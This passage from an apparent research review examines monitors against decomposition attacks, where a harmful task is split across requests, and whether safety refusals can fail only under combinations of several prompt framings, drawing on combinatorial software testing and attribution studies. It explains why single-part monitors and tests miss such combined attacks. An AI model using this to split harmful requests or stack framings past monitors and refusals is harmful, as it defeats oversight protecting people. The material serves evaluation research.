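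For an attacker who makes a single attempt, they derive the best possible trade-off. Since the harm requires every part, the service needs to block only one part of each task, and the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest other people want. Let D be the number of benign requests for that part, added up over all tasks, and B the average number of benign requests that the service is prepared to block. The lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is

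max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose 10 legitimate users want part A, 20 want B and 40 want C. Always blocking A stops the attack but turns away 10 of these 70 users. Blocking A half the time turns away 5 on average and lets the attack succeed half the time.

In their data, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 benign requests. Complete protection would therefore block 17.5% of the legitimate requests for these capabilities, and a service that blocks only 1% of them would still let 94% of attacks through. When the practical monitors they tested could block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, attackers succeeded 98% of the time against the best one.

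Understanding the requests better would not solve this. A monitor that tracked all users together and had perfect information about what each request provides stopped every attack, but it also blocked 22% of the benign requests for the same parts. An idealized monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any benign requests.

The cost can be far lower if the service can recognize legitimate users. The theoretical cost of complete protection fell to 0.8% when benign requests for each part came from a stable, familiar group of accounts, although attackers who could try again removed most of that advantage. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs either evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity or payment records, or limits on what users can do with the answers. These measures also reduce privacy and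 access.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the gains that Brown and colleagues report, because their simulated attacks left related traces across accounts and their benign traffic was not chosen to resemble the attacks. Adding legitimate security work that requires the same steps as the attacks to the benign traffic would show how many of the extra attacks would still be caught at the same false-alarm rate.

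## Whether a low interaction order can be inferred

A prompt with 20 optional instructions has more than a million possible combinations but only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If no more than three instructions interacted at once, an operator could measure those small groups and use the results to predict how a model would behave under any longer prompt. Software testers make a similar assumption, and they have failure records to support it.

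### The precedent in software

Kuhn and colleagues counted how many settings had to take particular values at once to trigger each known failure. They read 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier records from medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds data on network security software. The table gives the cumulative share of failures by number of settings involved.

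| Settings needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three settings or fewer account for 87% to 99% of the failures, and six or fewer account for all of them. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, one setting accounted for 93% and three or fewer for all. The share that pairs account for is much lower in some systems than in others, and was only 53% in an aircraft collision-avoidance program with deliberately planted errors. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, warn that the shares vary widely and that only further research can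 show how far they apply to other software.

Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) still describe almost all defects as interactions of a few settings. They report that testing small groups of settings can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing while using 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Fewer tests are needed because each one gives every setting a value and so covers many groups at once. For ten on-off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings, while exhaustive testing takes 1,024.

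NIST also suggests that the order might be low because few branches in a program depend on four or more variables, so few faults can depend on that many. Of 7,685 conditions in the "if" and "while" statements of avionics software, 74% involve one variable and 98% involve three or fewer. This can't be the full explanation, since most of the recorded failures involve more variables than a typical branch does. It also doesn't help with language models, because a model's response to an instruction doesn't pass through written conditions that someone could count.

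### What made the inference possible

Kuhn and colleagues say that testers can never know in advance how many settings must combine to cause a failure. They argue from experience that if no failure in a long record for one kind of application required more than four settings, testing all combinations of up to five is a sensible goal. This inference requires many recorded failures, a known trigger for each, and a new system that resembles the old ones.

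As a rule of thumb, if none of N diagnosed failures needs more than t settings, the share of all failures that do is probably below 3/N, or 0.1% for the 3,045 vulnerabilities. But this assumes that the diagnosed failures are representative of the rest, which is doubtful even in software. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to identify the trigger, and failures with complicated triggers may be the hardest to diagnose. In the browser and server records, some of the highest counts may instead be too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered when a report didn't make this clear.

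No comparable record seems to exist for prompts. Someone could build one by collecting prompts that produce failures and removing instructions from each, one at a time, while the failure persists. The remaining instructions would be a trigger for that failure. Several hundred such cases from real deployments would be much better evidence about interaction order than anything available now.

Randomness would make finding the trigger slower than in software. NIST describes ruling out any combination that appears in a passing test. This works only if the same input always produces the same result. A model that gives harmful help in 5% of its answers to some prompt will pass a single test 95% of the time, and 20 answers will all look safe 36% of the time. Testing each removal would therefore take dozens or hundreds of answers.

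Kuhn and colleagues list two further conditions for their method, and prompts meet neither well. First, each setting should have few distinct values, or values that testers can group into classes whose members all behave alike. "Persona present" is not such a class, since two personas can have different effects. Second, the outcome should not depend on complicated sequences of events, but the order of instructions can affect which one a model follows, as *ConInstruct* found for contradictory instructions.

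Without a record of diagnosed failures, the evidence has to come from experiments. Showing that the order is at most t requires crossing more than t factors, estimating the interactions above order t and finding them too small to matter. An experiment that crosses only t factors can't estimate those interactions.

### The orders tested so far

The table lists the main experiments in which researchers crossed instructions or other features of a prompt. The last column gives the highest-order interaction that they reported or that a reader can calculate from their published figures.

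| Experiment | Factors crossed | Highest interaction estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and Chattaraj, constraints | 2 at a time | Two-way |
| Jadhav and colleagues, coding | 3 | Three-way, averaged over levels |
| Khojah and colleagues, coding | 5 | Two-way or higher |
| An and colleagues, deference | 5 | Two-way, for 4 of 10 pairs |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization*, deference | 4 | None |
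| *Talked Out of the Truth*, deference | 2 | Two-way |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, role-play | 3 | Three-way |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, agents | 3, including one fact | Three-way |
| Gringras, scaffolds | 2 | Two-way |
| Tafveez, safety evidence | 2 | Two-way |
| Harvard course experiment, safety prompts | 3 | Two-way, direction only |
| McCauley and colleagues, warnings | 2 | Two-way |
| Shi and colleagues, hidden instructions | 2 | Two-way |
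| Fu and colleagues, inferred purpose | 2 | Two-way |

No experiment on safety behavior in this table estimated an interaction of more than three factors. The benchmarks with 12, 20 or 160 instructions in a prompt don't estimate one either, because they sample combinations without crossing the instructions and report averages or pairs. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also studied only pairs, and found that most combinations of two adversarial rewrites worked no better than their parts, while a small fraction worked better.

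In software, a smaller share of failures depends on each additional setting in a combination. The safety experiments show no such decline over the range they cover. Both experiments that estimated three-way contrasts found large ones, at −44 points in the role-play experiment and between −24 and +28 points in the agent experiment, depending on the model. Two experiments are a small sample, and researchers tend to cross factors that they expect to interact. Still, the interactions were large at the highest order measured, so these results give little basis for inferring that four-way interactions are negligible.

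The easiest next step would be to use An and colleagues' existing data to estimate the 22 interactions that their regression left out, including the five-way one. If each model answered all of the roughly 30,000 questions under every prompt, the standard error of the five-way contrast would be at most about 1.6 points. They measured deference rather than refusal, but the estimates would still test whether interactions get smaller at higher orders.

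### How the number of answers grows

Sampling error makes high-order interactions expensive to measure, because a two-way contrast combines four rates and a three-way contrast combines eight. With N independent answers per prompt and rates near p, the standard error of an m-way contrast is

√(2ᵐ × p(1 − p) / N)

Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points at the 5% significance level, with rates near 50%.

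| Interaction | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 4 | 780 | 3,100 |
| Three-way | 8 | 1,570 | 12,500 |
| Four-way | 16 | 3,140 | 50,000 |
| Five-way | 32 | 6,270 | 200,000 |

Each added factor doubles both the number of prompts and the number of answers needed per prompt, so the total number of answers quadruples. An experiment can use fewer answers if the rates are close to 0% or 100%, or if it tests the same requests under every prompt.

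The table also overstates how hard extreme interactions are to detect, because higher-order contrasts can be larger. A two-way contrast can't exceed 200 points, but a five-way contrast can reach 1,600. A handful of answers per prompt would reveal an interaction of several hundred points. Moderate interactions are harder to detect, and they could matter a great deal to an operator yet go unnoticed in any of the experiments above.

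Long prompts also create a multiple-testing problem. With 20 instructions, an analyst who tested all 1,140 triples at the 5% level would expect 57 significant results even if no three-way interaction existed. Correcting for this further increases the number of answers needed.

### A threshold that small groups don't reveal

Low-order tests can also fail in a way that collecting more answers won't fix. Suppose five framings each add one unit to a hidden score, and the model stops refusing when the score reaches four. The framings don't interact in their effect on the score. The fourth column of the table shows what an experimenter sees. The last column shows a gradual version, in which the log-odds of refusal start at 7 and each framing subtracts 2.

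| Framings present | Combinations | Hidden score | Refusal, sharp threshold | Refusal, gradual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 4.7% |

With the sharp threshold, all 25 prompts with one, two or three framings produce 100% refusal. They therefore look safe, and every two-way and three-way contrast calculated from them is zero. The refusal rate nevertheless has order five, with a five-way contrast of +400 points, even though the hidden score has order one.

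This resembles a harmful task that needs every part, except that no single framing is necessary here, because any four of the five are enough to prevent refusal. An experimenter who started with all five and removed one at a time, restoring it before removing the next, would see no change and might conclude that none of them mattered. Removing them cumulatively avoids this mistake, because refusal returns when only three are left.

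The gradual version is more realistic, and its result depends heavily on the scale. In log-odds, the effect of one framing is enough to predict the effect of all five combined. In percentage points, the single framings and pairs predict 62% refusal for the full combination, but the actual rate is 4.7%. Adding the triples makes the prediction worse, at −84%.

Log-odds are therefore the right choice in this example, but there may be too few non-refusals to estimate them well. With 1,000 answers per prompt, the experimenter would expect about one non-refusal with no framing and about seven with one framing. An effect estimated from such small counts could easily be off by a factor of two. A continuous measure would be more useful, such as the probability that the answer begins with a typical refusal word, or the strength of the harmful–benign contrast inside the model. If such a measure tracks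 the hidden score, it will move when the first framing is added, long before any answer changes.

### What full prompts can still catch

Every test in a software test suite for pairs sets all the factors, so the suite also covers some larger combinations and can find failures that need more than two settings. In a NIST example with five on-off settings, six tests cover all the pairs. One of those tests turns on four of the five settings, so it would expose the sharp threshold.

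That success is partly luck. If the tester swaps "on" and "off" for the first, second and fifth settings, the six tests still cover every pair, but none has more than three settings on, so they would miss the failure. Six combinations drawn at random would include at least one failing prompt 71% of the time.

A prompt with all five framings is certain to expose the threshold, so an operator should test the full prompt as well as its parts. But testing one full prompt isn't sufficient in general, because one instruction can cancel the effect of others. The full prompt would then pass even though a combination without that instruction fails.

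A failure found this way gives little information about the interaction order, because a group of settings of any size may have caused it. If a suite that covers every group of t settings passes, and the system always gives the same result for the same input, then any remaining failure needs more than t settings. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in several studies, suites covering groups of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it also says that nothing guarantees finding all defects.

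Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, applied a related method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They reordered the four answer options in multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. Six of the 24 possible orderings are enough to place any three options in every possible order. In several cases, the model changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions. The method finds inconsistent answers efficiently, but it doesn't show how many options have to change places before an answer changes.

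### The best case for a low order

Several results suggest that most interactions between parts of a prompt are simple. Harada and colleagues' regressions predicted joint success well from the number of constraints alone, at least within the range they were fitted to. In GPT-4o-mini's coding results, pairs of instructions accounted for almost all of the average departure from additivity. Contradictions between constraints also look mostly pairwise, since assuming a 6% chance of conflict per pair reproduces how often Vasileva's generator rejected random combinations. However, the generator can reject only the conflicts that its rules describe, and it would be hard to write a rule for a conflict among five constraints.

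The strongest argument comes from attribution studies, which break a model's output down into contributions from parts of its input. Researchers hide different subsets of the input, record the output each time and work out which words matter alone and which matter together. One common measure is the Fourier coefficient. Let f(S) be the output when only the parts in subset S are visible, out of n parts in total. The coefficient of a subset T is

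F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S, and |S ∩ T| is the number of parts of T that are visible. With just two parts, the coefficient of the pair is (Y₀₀ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₁₁)/4, a quarter of the two-way contrast. With more parts, it is a quarter of that contrast averaged over every way of showing or hiding the rest.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that about 200 coefficients reproduce a model's outputs as well as a much larger set does, both on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image captions. A 256-word review has 32,640 pairs of words, before counting larger groups, so nearly all possible interactions are negligible.

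They also found that the important interactions form a hierarchy: when three words have a large joint coefficient, the pairs among them usually do too. To test this, they took the subsets with the largest coefficients, removed one part at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller subset was also in that group. It was more than 80% of the time, on 20 inputs from the two tasks. If instructions behaved like this, a search could start with pairs and look for triples only where it had found interacting pairs.

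However, those two results came from DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images to captions, and neither model follows instructions. Butler and colleagues also applied their method to two Llama models with 8 billion parameters that answered questions about a text. Across all four tasks, reconstructions of the outputs that allowed interactions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than additive ones. This shows that interactions matter, but not that the hierarchy extends to the Llama models.

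In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions. They measured the log-odds of the correct answer. In their sparsity test, the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the output for every possible way of hiding words. Even 3% can be a large number of interactions. Their example question has 13 words including the options, which gives 16,384 possible interactions, and 3% of those is about 490.

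Sparse interactions aren't necessarily low-order either. Qin and colleagues call an interaction low-order if it involves up to a third of the words, which is four words in that example. They also found strong interactions involving more than two thirds.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, with ten words as variables. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt. The two models shared 2 to 22 interactions, which were strong and mostly low-order. The interactions found in only one model numbered 58 to 78, were often higher-order, and largely cancelled each other out. Lou and colleagues suggest that these unshared interactions behave like noise. If so, the part of a model's behavior that carries over to other models may be simpler than its behavior as a whole.

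Lou and colleagues cite a proof that such sparsity has to arise, but it can't serve as evidence for a low order because its first condition is that interactions above some order have no effect. Another condition is that the average output doesn't drop too sharply when fewer words are visible, and both the threshold and a task that needs every part violate it. The extraction method also favors sparse results because it divides the output into two kinds of interaction in whatever way leaves the fewest strong ones.

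### What a low average order can hide

Fourier coefficients can make a high-order failure look simple. In the Fourier decomposition of the sharp threshold with five framings, single framings account for 51% of the variation in refusal over the 32 prompts, pairs for 26%, triples for none, groups of four for 13% and the full set for 10%. Single framings and pairs together explain 77% of the variation, even though no prompt with fewer than four framings fails.

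The two descriptions are compatible because a Fourier coefficient averages over everything else in the prompt. The average effect of one framing includes the cases in which three others are already present and adding it changes the outcome. For example, if a harmful outcome needs three parts, all eight of its coefficients have the same size, 1/8. It therefore has a perfect hierarchy, yet testing each part and each pair reveals no harm.

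A finding of low order in this sense therefore suggests that a simple formula fitted to many full and partial prompts will be fairly accurate on average. It doesn't justify testing small groups of instructions by themselves and assuming that larger groups are safe. The formula may also be wrong for the combinations that cause failures, because its accuracy is averaged over all combinations and failures may be rare.

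### Masking words and adding instructions

If the attribution results held for whole system prompts, they would support a limited claim about instructions. An interaction among four words can involve at most four instructions, so the interaction order for deleting whole instructions is no higher than the order for deleting words from the same prompt. But the studies measured something different in several respects.

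Their results describe one fixed text. Qin and colleagues changed only the template around each question, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one case, this moved a four-word interaction from 0.52 to −0.06. When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same. Most were unstable even when the answer didn't change, and those involving the most words were the least stable. Adding an instruction changes a prompt more than capitalizing a word does, so interactions measured in the old prompt may not hold in the new one.

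Hiding words also produces text that no operator would write. A random mask hides about half of the words, so the model receives fragments with placeholder symbols. Operators mostly care about complete or nearly complete prompts. With 20 parts, only 0.02% of random masks leave at least 18 visible, so these prompts hardly affect the fit. Such data would not reveal an interaction that appears only when almost all parts are present.

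These studies also measure a different outcome, the probability of one token or of an answer the model had already given. Whether a model refuses depends on its whole answer, and an operator cares about the refusal rate over many requests. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover single tokens and don't include larger or closed models.

A study could close most of this gap by treating each instruction as one part and deleting it cleanly instead of masking it. The largest budget in *ProxySPEX* is 8 × n × log₂(n) inputs, or about 690 prompts for 20 instructions. With 100 answers per prompt, the study would need about 69,000 answers, not far above the 58,496 judgments in the role-play experiment. It would also have to include many prompts with only a few instructions deleted, or it would miss the same effects.

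### Refusal features that act as backups

Some evidence suggests that refusal itself depends on parts that can replace one another. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for features that contribute to refusal. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal state that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. Most of the features that proved necessary to the result were inactive on the harmful prompts (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Prakash and colleagues conclude that these features become active only after others are suppressed, and then help to maintain the refusal.

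This kind of redundancy produces interactions that tests of single parts miss. If either of two features is enough to maintain refusal, suppressing one has no effect, but suppressing both removes the refusal. With five such features, suppressing any four would change nothing. A model could therefore appear robust to each of several disturbances and still fail when they occur together.

Instructions in a prompt may not act on these features one at a time, so the result doesn't show that refusal has a high interaction order in terms of instructions. It gives a plausible reason why a model's refusals might persist through several framings and then fail. The study also doesn't show how many features can back each other up, because the statistical model Prakash and colleagues used to look for interactions contains only single features and pairs.
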